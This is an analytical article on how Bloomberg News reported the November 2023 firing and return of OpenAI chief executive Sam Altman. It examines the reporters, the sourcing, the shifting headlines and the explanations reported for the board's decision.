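# Bloomberg's coverage of Sam Altman's firing and return at OpenAI, November 2023

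## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and who reported it for Bloomberg?

On Friday, 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. He got the job back within five days, after nearly all of the company's staff threatened to leave and Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return. The directors who removed him gave very little explanation, so the public learned about the events that week largely from journalists and their anonymous sources. Bloomberg News, the news agency of the financial-data company Bloomberg L.P., published at least ten stories between that Friday and Monday, and Bloomberg Television covered the events on air. The reporters wrote before any participant had testified under oath, and readers can now check their work against later evidence.

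### The board and the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. By 2019, according to Fortune (2023), its leaders had realized that the research would need very large sums of money, and they created a for-profit subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. The nonprofit kept control of the subsidiary, so investors such as Microsoft could put in billions and receive a right to limited profits, but no vote on who ran the company. Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023), in *Race to reinstate Sam Altman as OpenAI CEO reaches impasse*, put Microsoft's commitment at about $13 billion. Part of that was in computing credits. Microsoft had no seat on the board. In its announcement of the firing, OpenAI (2023) described the nonprofit as the "overall governing body for all OpenAI activities".

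The nonprofit's January 2016 bylaws let a majority of directors remove any other director by written consent, without warning or a formal meeting. As the board shrank, removal took fewer votes. OpenAI listed eight directors in its 2019 account of the new subsidiary. During 2023 the investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd left, leaving six: Altman; Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman; Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley removed Altman. A majority of six required all four votes, including that of Sutskever, who worked under Altman.

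OpenAI has since changed this arrangement. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation and a company called OpenAI Group now share one mission, and D'Angelo sits on the Foundation's board.

### The five days

Times are Pacific, the time zone of OpenAI's headquarters.

- 17 November, about noon: Sutskever tells Altman on a video call that the board is firing him.
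- 17 November: The board makes Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.
- 17 November, within hours: Brockman, whom the board has removed as chairman, resigns from the company.
- 19 November, midday: Altman and Brockman are at OpenAI's offices for talks about a return.
- 19 November, night: The board appoints Emmett Shear, former head of the streaming site Twitch, in Murati's place.
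- 19 November, about midnight: Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announces that Altman and Brockman will lead a new research team at Microsoft.
- 20 November: Staff publish a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigns and Altman returns. Some 745 of about 770 employees eventually sign, Sutskever among them.
- 21 November, about 10 p.m.: OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for Altman's return under a new board. On the East Coast it is already 22 November, the date that many accounts give.

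*Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), a running compilation of posts and news excerpts, includes both Nadella's post and OpenAI's notice of the agreement. The Microsoft jobs were less settled than the post implied, and Nadella soon admitted on the television channel CNBC that neither man had officially signed on. Altman's return became formal a few days after the agreement. Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO*, reported that on 29 November OpenAI confirmed Altman as chief executive, Murati went back to her old post, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, formerly of the software company Salesforce; Larry Summers, the former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member who stayed from the old board.

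### Who wrote what

Rachel Metz wrote Bloomberg's first story on the firing. *OpenAI Ousts Altman as CEO; Board Says It Lost Confidence in Him* (2023), a copy on the company's legal news service, Bloomberg Law, begins with the board's statement and Murati's appointment. Its time stamp corresponds to 5:26 p.m. in San Francisco, more than five hours after the firing. That stamp applies only to the copy and may mark an update, so it doesn't show how quickly Metz published the story.

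Bloomberg published a fuller account the same evening, and an Internet Archive capture shows that it was online before 8 p.m. Hannah Miller, Brad Stone, Shirin Ghaffary and Ashlee Vance share the lead byline. The syndicated copy on the site of the Canadian channel BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI Altman Ouster Followed Debates Between Altman, Board* (2023), has only "Bloomberg News" at the top. A line at the foot credits Emily Chang, Metz, Priya Anand, Jackie Davalos and Sarah McBride with assistance, so at least nine journalists contributed to the story.

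Bloomberg had also changed that story's headline by 12:18 a.m. Bloomberg Law's *Silicon Valley Boardroom Coup Leads to Ouster of an AI Champion* (2023) has the same opening paragraphs under the new title. The word "coup" was contested that night. At a staff meeting on the Friday, employees had asked Sutskever whether the firing was a coup or a hostile takeover, and he had said it was not. Anyone who saw only the second headline would have taken the employees' suspicion as fact.

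A smaller group wrote most of the weekend coverage. On 18 November, Chang, Vance, Edward Ludlow and Dina Bass reported that Microsoft and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. On the 19th, *Sam Altman was fundraising in the Middle East* (Ludlow and Vance, 2023) described an AI chip venture, code-named Tigris, for which Altman had been seeking investors before the firing; Bass and Metz assisted. The same day, Chang, Ludlow, Metz and Bass reported that talks on Altman's return had stalled, and that evening Vance, Bass, Ludlow and Chang reported that Murati intended to rehire Altman and Brockman. On the 20th, Vance, Ludlow and Vlad Savov covered the employee letter.

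Ludlow's name is on all five of these stories and Vance's on four. This overlap is ordinary newsroom practice, and it let the reporters build on what they had learned the day before. It also means the stories are not independent sources. If two of them agree on a point, the same reporter may have heard it from the same person both times.

The longer pieces had other authors. Max Chafkin and Metz wrote *The Doomed Mission Behind Sam Altman's Shock Ouster From OpenAI*, which Bloomberg published on 19 November and revised the next day as its "Big Take", the label for its main feature of the day. On 8 December, Bloomberg published *OpenAI's Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023), a reconstruction of the board's reasoning. The BNN Bloomberg copy again carries no lead byline and credits Ghaffary and McBride with assistance. Ellen Huet returned to the subject in a Bloomberg podcast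 series in 2024.

Some of these reporters already knew the people involved. In August 2023, Chang published interviews with Nadella and Altman in *Microsoft & OpenAI CEOs* (2023), an episode of her program, The Circuit with Emily Chang. In June, Altman had told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important," a remark about OpenAI's structure that became awkward in November. Guest and Meaker (2023) quoted it in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, after the board had tried and failed to remove him. Altman spoke to Bloomberg again after his return, in an interview that the December account draws on, but he declined to go into what had happened.

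This kind of access helps a news agency get calls returned on a Friday night. But Altman and Nadella ended up on the same side of the dispute, and the directors who had voted for the firing were not talking publicly. The attributions in each story are the only clues to whether its information came from people around the board or from people who wanted Altman back.

### How to read the attributions

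Bloomberg's reporters attach a short description to each anonymous source. In common newsroom usage, "direct knowledge" means that the source took part in the events, witnessed them or saw the documents. "Familiar with the matter" is weaker, because it covers both participants and any lawyer, adviser or colleague they have briefed. "Familiar with the thinking of" someone means that the person confides in the source, who is often an aide or ally. This can be a way for the person to get a view into print without being named.

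The first-night report uses several of these grades of attribution. Bloomberg attributed its central claim, that Altman had clashed with directors over the speed and safety of AI development, to "a person with direct knowledge of the matter". Someone with direct knowledge of Nadella's thinking described him as furious, which limits the possible sources to people close to him. "A person close to" Altman said he was in good spirits late that evening. None of these sources is obviously neutral, but the descriptions at least show which side of the quarrel some of them were on.

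Sometimes the description of a source doesn't fit the claim well. The first-night report attributes Altman's search for chip money to a person with knowledge of the investment proposal. Two sentences later, it states that Sutskever and his allies on the board resented the fundraising, with only the attribution "the person said". Read literally, this is the same person, who is described only as knowing about the proposal. That person may well have also known how the directors felt, but the report doesn't establish this, so the second claim deserves less confidence than the first.

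The number of sources also matters. A story based on one source will reflect that person's mistakes and motives unless the reporter can check the account against a document or a second person's version. A reporter with several sources can compare what they say and drop anything only one of them asserts. Ludlow and Vance were careful to mark the difference. They cited "people familiar with the matter" for the Middle East fundraising, two people for the claim that Altman had urged investors to consider his new ventures, and one person for the claim that the Japanese investor SoftBank was on a waiting list to buy OpenAI shares. They also wrote, without attribution, that Altman's side ventures had complicated an already strained relationship with the board. That sentence is the reporters' own synthesis, and readers can't tell what supports it.

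Several sources are better than one only if they learned what they know separately. Readers cannot tell from the phrase "people familiar" whether the sources did, and the phrase may refer to only two people. Three executives who sat in the same meeting, or who had spent the weekend in Altman's house planning his return, could give matching accounts of something none of them had seen.

Conflicting reports from two other outlets that week show why counting sources is not enough. The news agency Reuters, citing two people, reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful AI discovery before the firing. The technology site The Verge, citing one person, reported that the board had never received such a letter. In *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, the writer Nick Heer noted that Reuters had two sources and The Verge had one. But both reports could be right if researchers wrote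 a letter that never reached the board. It matters more which of the three sources was in a position to know what the directors had read.

Bloomberg usually adds why a source wants anonymity. In the first-night report, the person was "discussing private information". In the story on the stalled talks, the reason given was that the negotiations were private. These explanations tell readers why the source isn't named, but not why the person chose to talk. OpenAI, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund Mubadala all declined to comment on Tigris, which shows that Bloomberg gave them a chance to object and they didn't take it, but doesn't confirm the story.

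The reporters also used material from named people, such as Brockman's posts about the video call and a staff memo by Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer. Readers can check this material, but it still expresses the view of people who opposed the firing.

### One headline, several versions

News agencies update a developing story under the same headline, replacing the old text at the same web address. The Big Take feature is a good example because other sites copied its opening at different times.

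The earliest surviving text of the feature is an excerpt on the trading-news site CryptoCraft, titled *The Doomed Mission Behind Sam Altman's Shock Ouster From OpenAI*. It describes Altman on stage at OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November, then says he would be fired eleven days later and "replaced by chief technology officer Mira Murati". An Internet Archive capture shows that the feature was online by 4:14 p.m. on 19 November, when Murati was still interim chief executive. That clause went out of date a few hours later, when the board replaced her with Shear.

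By noon on 20 November, the same sentence in Bloomberg Law's *The Doomed Mission Behind Sam Altman's Shock Ouster From OpenAI* (2023) no longer mentioned Murati and went directly from the firing to the "chaotic weekend" that followed. The headline of this copy ends in "(3)", which is how Bloomberg numbers updates. Four hours earlier, Bloomberg Law's *Inside OpenAI's Shock Firing of Sam Altman* (2023), a page promoting the feature, had avoided the problem by referring to a period of tumult "that has yet to resolve itself".

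The latest surviving version of the opening is in *What Actually Happened at OpenAI and the Sacking of Sam Altman?*, a summary on the financial-advice site Advisorpedia that reproduces long passages of the feature. This version continues past the weekend. The board ignores the executives and investors who want Altman back and hires Shear, and then nearly all of the employees threaten to quit. Advisorpedia shortened the text in places, so its exact wording is not reliable evidence of Bloomberg's. It also doesn't show whether Chafkin and Metz added Shear and the employee letter at the same time or separately. But the additions change the opening's subject from a company replacing its founder with a deputy to a staff revolt against the board.

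The feature's publication date is therefore a poor guide to what Bloomberg knew that day. The Advisorpedia text also mentions Microsoft's shares reaching a record, which happened on Monday, the day after the feature first appeared. Only claims that appear in a copy from the 19th can safely be dated to that day.

Bloomberg's story on the stalled talks survives with two openings that differ in emphasis more than in facts. In the version preserved in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI*, efforts to reinstate Altman "reached an impasse". In the copy by Chang and colleagues that Fortune republished, executives and investors are "racing" to get him reinstated and have reached an impasse, but a decision could come quickly. Both versions cite people familiar with the negotiations and give the makeup and role of the board as the obstacle. The second makes Altman's quick return seem more likely than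 the first does.

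## What did Bloomberg report about the fight to bring Altman back?

Bloomberg's first-night report did not suggest that anyone was trying to bring Altman back. One unnamed person expected him to start another company and work with former OpenAI employees. But the source who described Nadella as furious also said the news had "blindsided" him, a clue to where the pressure on the board would come from.

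On Saturday Bloomberg reported that Nadella was blindsided, citing "people familiar with the situation". Nadella supported this on Monday, when he told the podcast On With Kara Swisher (2023) that he had learned of the change from a call on Friday and that the board should "at the very least" have consulted Microsoft. Bloomberg's report is still the only source for the claim that he was furious. In public he mostly reassured customers.

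### Investors press the board, 18 November

The Verge reported Altman's possible return before Bloomberg did. On Saturday it reported that the board was discussing a return with him, according to Kaur's (2023) one-sentence summary for Reuters, *OpenAI board in discussions with Sam Altman to return as CEO*. Bloomberg credited The Verge and Forbes with earlier details of the campaign.

Bloomberg reported that investors were pressing OpenAI's board to reinstate Altman. An early version of the story survives as NDTV's *OpenAI Investors Press Company's Board To Bring Back Sam Altman As CEO* (2023), which the Indian broadcaster published unedited from a syndicated feed. Thrive Capital was talking to Microsoft about bringing Altman back, and one person said that the investment firm Tiger Global Management had joined the effort. Nadella had promised to support Altman in whatever he did next. Thrive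 had leverage over OpenAI because it was due to lead the planned tender offer for employees' shares. It had not yet wired the money, and it had told OpenAI that Altman's departure would affect its actions.

In that version, multiple people had described a scenario in which directors would step down "as soon as this weekend". By Sunday morning in California, Bloomberg's *OpenAI board urged by Microsoft, investors to restore Altman* (2023) reported that directors had considered resigning but were "currently balking". The update also described Microsoft as more active, working with the other investors to bring Altman back. The investors were already reviewing possible new directors, including Bret Taylor.

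Bloomberg's early version was not wrong, because it had presented the resignations as one possibility in a changing situation. But several sources had described an outcome that their side wanted and only the directors could deliver. Altman's supporters inside the company were also hopeful. The Information quoted a Saturday-night memo in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, expressed optimism about getting Altman back and promised staff an update by mid-morning on Sunday.

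### Two plans for one job, 19 November

By early Sunday afternoon the talks were stuck on the future of the board. The directors had agreed in principle to step down, Chang and colleagues reported, but had so far refused to do so officially. A person with knowledge of the discussions said the leaders of the push for the board to resign included Kwon, Lightcap and Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive two days earlier.

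Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Negotiations to Reinstate Altman Snag Over Board Role* (2023), an update time-stamped 2:21 p.m. in San Francisco, added that Altman wanted a statement absolving him of wrongdoing. In the copy that Time republished, the directors had only "initially" agreed to resign, so their resignation sounded less likely than it had an hour earlier. Engadget's *Sam Altman will not be returning to OpenAI* later cited Bloomberg's report of a demand that OpenAI publicly apologize to Altman, which went further than a statement clearing him.

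Several people also told Bloomberg that Taylor "will be on the new board". They were right, but the wording was too firm because nobody had yet agreed on a new board. Bloomberg had called Taylor a contender that morning. On Tuesday it again wrote only that he "could" serve, and he became chairman that night.

Nadella's role is less clear. Some of Bloomberg's sources said he was "leading the charge" on talks between the factions. Nadella told Swisher that he "didn't engage with the OpenAI board" over the weekend and knew only one director, D'Angelo. But in the same answer he said he had told OpenAI that Microsoft would be happy to see Altman back, and when Swisher later asked about the board's concerns, he referred to "my conversations with them." Both accounts could be true if he negotiated mainly through executives and investors. He also had a reason to play down his role, since Microsoft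 had no formal say in who ran OpenAI. Bloomberg's sources may have wanted the board to think that OpenAI's largest investor was leading the effort.

Bloomberg reported that evening, citing people with direct knowledge of the matter, that Murati planned to rehire Altman and Brockman, in roles still to be settled, and was negotiating with D'Angelo, who was representing the board. Minutes later, according to Robison's *OpenAI names Twitch cofounder Emmett Shear new interim CEO* (2023), The Information reported that Sutskever had told staff that Shear was taking over and Altman was not coming back. Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) confirmed Shear's appointment through its own source and credited The Information with the news. Chang posted that Altman "is in shock", so she was probably in touch with him or someone close to him that night.

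Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Murati Aims to Re-Hire Altman, Brockman After Exits* described Murati's plan correctly, but its headline alone suggested the wrong outcome. The article also reported, citing one person with direct knowledge of the search, that the directors wanted their own chief executive and had approached at least two prominent technology executives. It cautioned that Altman's eventual role, if any, was unclear. Murati couldn't carry out her plan without the board, which appointed Shear instead. Bloomberg knew about the search but not that it was nearly over, and The Information reported the result first.

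### The letter and the money, 20 November

Other outlets also beat Bloomberg to the employee letter. Wired reported on Monday morning that more than 490 people had signed, Swisher soon posted a count of 505, and The Wall Street Journal also reported it early. Bloomberg credited Wired in its own story, which survives in the South China Morning Post as *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. By then, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) put the count at 747 by the end of the day.

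The staff wrote in their letter that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees". They also wrote that Microsoft had assured them of jobs, which made their threat to quit believable because they would have somewhere to go together. Bloomberg was inconsistent about how definite the threat was. That week it wrote in one place that the signatories "would quit" and in another that they "might quit", which is a much weaker commitment.

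On the same day, Bloomberg reported that Thrive, Tiger Global and Khosla Ventures, an early OpenAI investor, were still trying to bring Altman back. *OpenAI Investors, Led by Thrive, Angle to Bring Back Altman* cited a person with knowledge of the matter, who said that Thrive was going ahead with the tender offer, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, on the assumption that he would return. If he didn't, employees might lose their chance to sell their shares. Many of the people signing the letter therefore had a financial interest in its success.

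Investors had even more to lose. A week earlier, sellers had been offering blocks of private OpenAI shares at prices that valued the company at more than $100 billion. That market dried up on the Friday, leaving hundreds of millions of dollars of transactions pending. Some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero, a person familiar with the discussions told Bloomberg, and the reporters added that the move "seemed designed to pressure the board". That remark was useful because such a threat works only if the board hears about it, and a news story delivers it quickly. The same applies to the lawsuits some investors were considering, which Bloomberg attributed to people familiar with the investors' thinking. *OpenAI's venture capital investors keeping legal action on the table* (Mathews, 2023) gave a similar account in Fortune that afternoon.

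Vinod Khosla, the co-founder of Khosla Ventures, was one of the few investors to speak under his own name. He told Bloomberg he believed D'Angelo was unwilling to change his position. Khosla said the process would go smoothly if D'Angelo followed Sutskever, who had apologized that morning and signed the letter, but that otherwise there would be "a multi-month legal battle". The two sides reached an agreement the next night, and D'Angelo kept his board seat.

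### Nadella's interview with Emily Chang

Nadella gave Chang a Bloomberg Television interview on Monday, less than a day after announcing that Altman would join Microsoft. He was no longer insisting on Altman joining. "Irrespective of where Sam is, he's working with Microsoft," he said. When Chang asked whether Altman was now a Microsoft employee, Nadella avoided a yes or no. He said Altman and Brockman were "in the process of joining", according to BGR's *Satya Nadella Doesn't Know If Sam Altman Actually Works For Microsoft*.

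Nadella told Chang that nobody had told him why Altman was fired, and that the board had mentioned nothing Altman did "other than some breakdown in communications". Bloomberg's *Microsoft CEO Signals Willingness to Have Altman Rejoin OpenAI* (2023) reported these comments, along with Nadella's continued confidence in Altman's leadership and openness to his return.

These remarks are good evidence of what Microsoft knew, or at least of what it was prepared to admit, but they do little to show that the board had no case. Nadella told Swisher that he had hardly dealt with the directors. They also had reason to be careful about what they told an investor who was publicly backing Altman.

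Speaking about governance, Nadella told Chang that "surprises are bad". When she asked whether he wanted a board seat for himself or another Microsoft executive, he answered in general terms that Microsoft "would definitely want some governance changes", according to Jones (2023), in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*.

That day, anonymous sources familiar with Microsoft's thinking had told Bloomberg that Altman could return to OpenAI only if the current board resigned and the company changed its governance so that nothing similar could happen again. Nadella publicly endorsed only the governance condition. When Swisher asked whether Microsoft would keep working with OpenAI if the board stayed, Nadella said that this was not his decision and that he was happy to continue.

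Nadella also gave interviews to CNBC and Swisher. CNBC (2023) billed its interview that afternoon as his first media appearance, and in it he said he was "open to both options" for OpenAI's staff. When the interviewer, Jon Fortt, invited him to explain the dispute between Altman and the board, Nadella talked about profit and safety instead. Swisher pressed him hardest on what Microsoft stood to gain, suggesting that it might get OpenAI "for free" if the employees moved over. He denied that this was the aim, and told her that Microsoft had the rights and the people to continue without OpenAI and would never again let itself be surprised like this.

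Nadella presented both outcomes as equally acceptable, but Anurag Rana and Andrew Girard, analysts at Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, wrote that hiring most of OpenAI's employees carried a high legal risk for Microsoft. They thought Microsoft might prefer Altman's return.

### Negotiations resume, 20–21 November

On Monday night Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, sent staff a memo that Bloomberg reviewed. She wrote that management was holding "intense discussions" to unify the company. Management was talking to Altman, Shear and the directors, but would not get a final answer from them that night. The talks would resume in the morning, "when everyone's had a little more sleep". The Irish Times also quoted the memo.

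Bloomberg had the memo itself, so it did not have to rely on anyone's memory of it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in 'Intense Discussions' to Quell Potential Staff Mutiny* (2023) also noted that Makanju had not explained how much contact there was with Altman. But management sent the memo to calm employees who were threatening to leave, and Makanju assured them that there was a plan without saying what it was.

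In another leaked memo, sent on Tuesday, Peter Deng, a vice president of product, told staff to "get back to shipping" and announced that ChatGPT's voice feature would be free for all users. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Encourages Staff to Focus on Work Despite Boardroom Chaos* (2023) cited a person familiar with the decision, who said management wanted worried customers to know that OpenAI was still operating. The article also reported that ChatGPT had a partial outage the same afternoon.

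Bloomberg's more important story on Tuesday was that Altman, Shear and at least one director, D'Angelo, had opened direct negotiations, according to people with knowledge of the matter. Brian Chesky, chief executive of the home-rental company Airbnb, was representing Altman. Shear was representing D'Angelo and the board, and Taylor was acting more as a mediator. Sequoia Capital, another venture capital firm, had joined the investors who wanted Altman back. One person said there was a push to finish before Thanksgiving, two days later.

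Several people also told Bloomberg that the directors had largely refused to engage with Altman until Monday. This seems to conflict with The Verge's Saturday report that the board was in discussions with him, and with the "weekend-long talks" that Axios described. The most likely explanation is that the talks went through intermediaries. Bloomberg reported on Sunday that investors and executives were negotiating with the board on Altman's behalf, and a source could reasonably call that a discussion with Altman even if no director had spoken to him.

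The most surprising detail in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023) was about Shear. People familiar with the matter said that he too had been "left in the dark" about the firing. He had told people close to OpenAI that he would not stay unless the board gave him its reasons clearly and in writing. His complaint was more damaging than Nadella's because the board had appointed him and he represented it in the talks. However, Bloomberg heard it from people he had told or people they had told. The complaint shows that the directors had not given him an account he could accept, but they may still have had reasons.

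Shear never had to carry out the threat, because the deal ended his job. Chloe Taylor (2023) reported in *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement* that Shear said he was "deeply pleased" with the result.

### Who was talking, and who was not

Most of what Bloomberg reported during these days concerned investors, executives and Microsoft, and most of it probably came from them or their advisers. They all wanted the board to give way. By Sunday, Bloomberg had reported that Altman wanted new directors and a statement clearing him, and by Monday it had reported Microsoft's conditions. It published no comparable list of what the directors wanted.

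D'Angelo did not respond to Bloomberg's emailed request for comment on Monday. The stories mention Toner and McCauley mainly in lists of names. A few details may have come from the board's side. The person who knew about the search for a chief executive could have been a director, but could equally have been one of the people approached or someone they had told. Another unnamed person gave one of the few details about how the directors were choosing, saying that Shear had won them over because he recognized the threats that AI presents.

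The imbalance affected how the directors came across, though it did not make the reports false, and Bloomberg could not force the directors to talk. The people who described them as balking, refusing and digging in were often their opponents. Bloomberg could report what the board did within hours, but it explained little about why the board had acted, relying instead on the general dispute over safety and commercial growth.

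### The return

OpenAI announced the agreement on X, so no outlet had an exclusive on the outcome. Bloomberg's first account, preserved as *Altman to return as OpenAI CEO with Taylor, Summers on new board*, attributed the reversal to the employees' threat to quit. A later version, republished as InvestmentNews' *Sam Altman to return as CEO at OpenAI*, also called the reversal "a significant victory" for Microsoft, which had worked with other investors to bring Altman back. Both versions disclosed that Larry Summers, one of the new directors, was a paid contributor to Bloomberg Television.

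Bloomberg reported what Altman had given up only in the later version. One person familiar with the negotiations said he had agreed not to take a board seat at first, to get the deal done. On Tuesday Bloomberg had reported a scenario in which he would join a transitional board, so that part of the plan had fallen through. Another person said he had agreed to an internal investigation into the conduct that led to his dismissal. Shear had promised an independent investigation when he took the job, and the law firm WilmerHale eventually carried one out.

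Bloomberg was slower than Axios to report which directors were leaving. Its later version reported that the parties were still deciding which old directors besides D'Angelo would stay, while Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) reported that Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were all leaving.

Bloomberg's forecast about Microsoft was half right. One person said the company would "certainly" have an observer on the new board and possibly one or more seats. A week later The Information, followed by Reuters, reported that neither Microsoft nor the venture investors would get seats, according to *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023). Microsoft got only an observer, as Metz reported that evening. In January 2024 Nadella told Bloomberg in Davos that he was "not interested" in a board seat, according to Business Insider.

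## What reasons did Bloomberg give for the firing, and how did they change?

On the first night, Bloomberg attributed the firing to a dispute over how fast and how safely to develop AI. Three weeks later, it reported that directors no longer trusted what Altman told them and believed they could not supervise him. The second explanation is closer to the only reason the board gave in public. *Here are the latest twists in the OpenAI shakeup* (Oreskovic, 2023) quotes the board's statement that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities".

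The first-night report quoted only the first half of that sentence. The second half explains that candor mattered because the directors had to oversee the company and depended on its chief executive for information. Without that half, the sentence reads like an accusation about one particular lie. Metz later told Huet (2024) in *OpenAI Part 5*, an episode of Bloomberg's Foundering podcast, that the statement was "so vague that it left all this room open for speculation". Ghaffary recalled the scramble on the night of the firing to find out what Altman had lied about.

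### Speed, products and safety

Bloomberg began its first-night report by stating, without attribution, that the firing followed "a series of escalating disagreements" about keeping AI safe while making money from it. It supported this in the next paragraph with an account from one person with direct knowledge of the matter, who said Altman had clashed with directors, especially Sutskever, over how quickly to develop generative AI, how to sell it and how to limit its potential harm to the public.

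Bloomberg carefully wrote in the headline only that the firing "followed" these debates, but most readers would infer that the debates caused it. Someone can know about an argument firsthand without knowing why four directors voted as they did. The reporters also wrote that similar disagreements explained why Elon Musk broke with OpenAI in 2018 and why the employees who founded Anthropic, a rival AI company, left in 2020. This history made the explanation plausible and easier to accept on one person's word.

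The report also described a more personal conflict. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities a month earlier because of friction with Altman and Brockman, and Sutskever had then appealed to the board and won over some members, including Toner. Bloomberg gave no source for any of this.

The New York Times also combined the two elements of Bloomberg's first explanation that weekend, in a story that Deccan Herald republished. Three people familiar with Sutskever's thinking said he feared that Altman was paying too little attention to the dangers of AI, and two of them said he also objected to his diminished role. OpenAI had promoted Jakub Pachocki, a researcher who had ranked below Sutskever, to a position alongside him. These reports are fairly good evidence that Sutskever was worried about safety, but much weaker evidence of what persuaded D'Angelo, Toner and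 McCauley.

Further down, the first-night report covered Altman's outside fundraising. Bloomberg's source said Sutskever and his allies were concerned that Altman's new businesses might not have the same kind of governance as OpenAI. This concern about oversight was closer to the board's own statement than the material at the top of the story was.

### What the Tigris story added

Bloomberg reported on the first night that Altman was seeking tens of billions of dollars from Middle Eastern sovereign wealth funds for a chip company to compete with Nvidia. Two days later, Ludlow and Vance reported that the project was code-named Tigris and that Altman wanted to build tensor processing units, chips designed for heavy AI workloads. They reported that he had talked to SoftBank, Mubadala and Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund about this venture and about a separate hardware device he was developing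 with the former Apple designer Jony Ive. Microsoft was interested in backing the chip company, which did not yet exist.

The New York Times also reported on the chip plan. Silicon UK credited the Times with reporting that, during a trip to the Middle East in October, Altman had pitched custom chips for training AI models, and credited Bloomberg with the code name and the list of investors. Data Center Dynamics credited Bloomberg with reporting the venture first. Ludlow and Vance claimed only that the code name and "many details" of the plan's scale and focus were new.

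The detail most relevant to the firing was that cheaper chips would lower the cost of running ChatGPT, according to people familiar with the pitch. OpenAI might therefore have become a customer of a company its own chief executive had started. Data Center Dynamics also noted an October Reuters report that OpenAI was considering making its own chips. A director could reasonably have asked whether Altman was raising money for a business that OpenAI might want for itself, though Ludlow and Vance did not report that any director had.

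In December the New York Times came closer to connecting the chip project with the firing. Its account, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser republished as *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, cited three people who said the board was concerned that Altman was not sharing all his plans for the project. That concern about disclosure would fit the words "not consistently candid". The Times also dated Altman's meetings with Middle East investors to September, not October.

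### The custom chatbots and effective altruism

Chafkin and Metz's Big Take feature, published the same day as the Tigris story, still focused on the conflict over safety and commerce. As a recent example, they reported that Sutskever was angry about the custom chatbots Altman had announced at the developer conference on 6 November. Bloomberg later reported that the directors were already discussing Altman's removal earlier in the autumn. If so, the chatbots may have hardened Sutskever's view but are unlikely to have started the process.

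The feature also described the board as influenced by effective altruism, which it called a "pseudo-philosophical movement". Effective altruists try to work out, often with numbers, how a given amount of money or effort can do the most good. They might compare malaria prevention in Africa with a campaign against factory farming. Many also believe that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and that preventing this should be a priority.

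"Pseudo-philosophical" is an insult, since it means that the movement only pretends to be philosophy. Academic philosophers helped found effective altruism, and critics can dispute their arguments, but Chafkin and Metz used the label as if it were neutral. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* uses a similar phrase, "obscure pseudo-philosophy", but it is an openly critical essay. Three days after the feature appeared, Bloomberg (2023) described the movement as one that "aims to quantify how to do the most good for humanity". That article attributed its harsh criticism to Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, who had called the movement "dogmatic and self-aggrandizing" in a letter.

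The label encouraged readers to see the firing as the work of believers in a strange doctrine rather than of directors with a complaint about their chief executive. It also fit some directors better than others. The New York Times reported that Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement and that Sutskever increasingly shared its beliefs about AI, but it made neither claim about D'Angelo, whose vote was just as necessary.

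In *OpenAI #12*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI and is worried about its dangers, later called the explanation based on safety and effective altruism "a false narrative largely spread by Altman's allies". He was responding to the explanation in general, not to Bloomberg's wording. He did think these issues had motivated Altman's attempt to remove directors. He said that anonymous sources had confirmed his account, so readers can't check it any more easily than Bloomberg's.

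### Early denials that safety was the cause

Two senior people at OpenAI contradicted the safety explanation within three days. One of them, Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff in a memo on Saturday that the firing was due to a breakdown in communication, and not to malfeasance or OpenAI's "financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices." Ludlow and Vance quoted the memo in the Tigris story directly after repeating that Altman and the board had differed over safety, speed and commercialization, and did not try to reconcile the two accounts.

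Both could be true, because Lightcap was ruling out a scandal over OpenAI's handling of safety, and directors can disagree with a chief executive about the pace of development without finding that the company broke a safety rule. Lightcap also had no vote on the firing, and he wanted to reassure employees. According to the New York Times, the directors had told about 15 executives on Friday afternoon that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons.

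Shear (2023) gave a more direct denial in a post on X at about 1 a.m. on Monday. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job, and that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He wrote that its reasoning was "completely different from that".

Even without a "specific" disagreement over safety, directors could still have worried that Altman was too unreliable to lead a company building dangerous technology. But "completely different" is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's first explanation, which centered on disagreements about safety. Shear had a reason to play down safety, since he was trying to keep OpenAI's staff and customers, and he added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling its models. He also seems to have learned little about the board's reasons, since Bloomberg reported the next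 day that he wanted them in writing.

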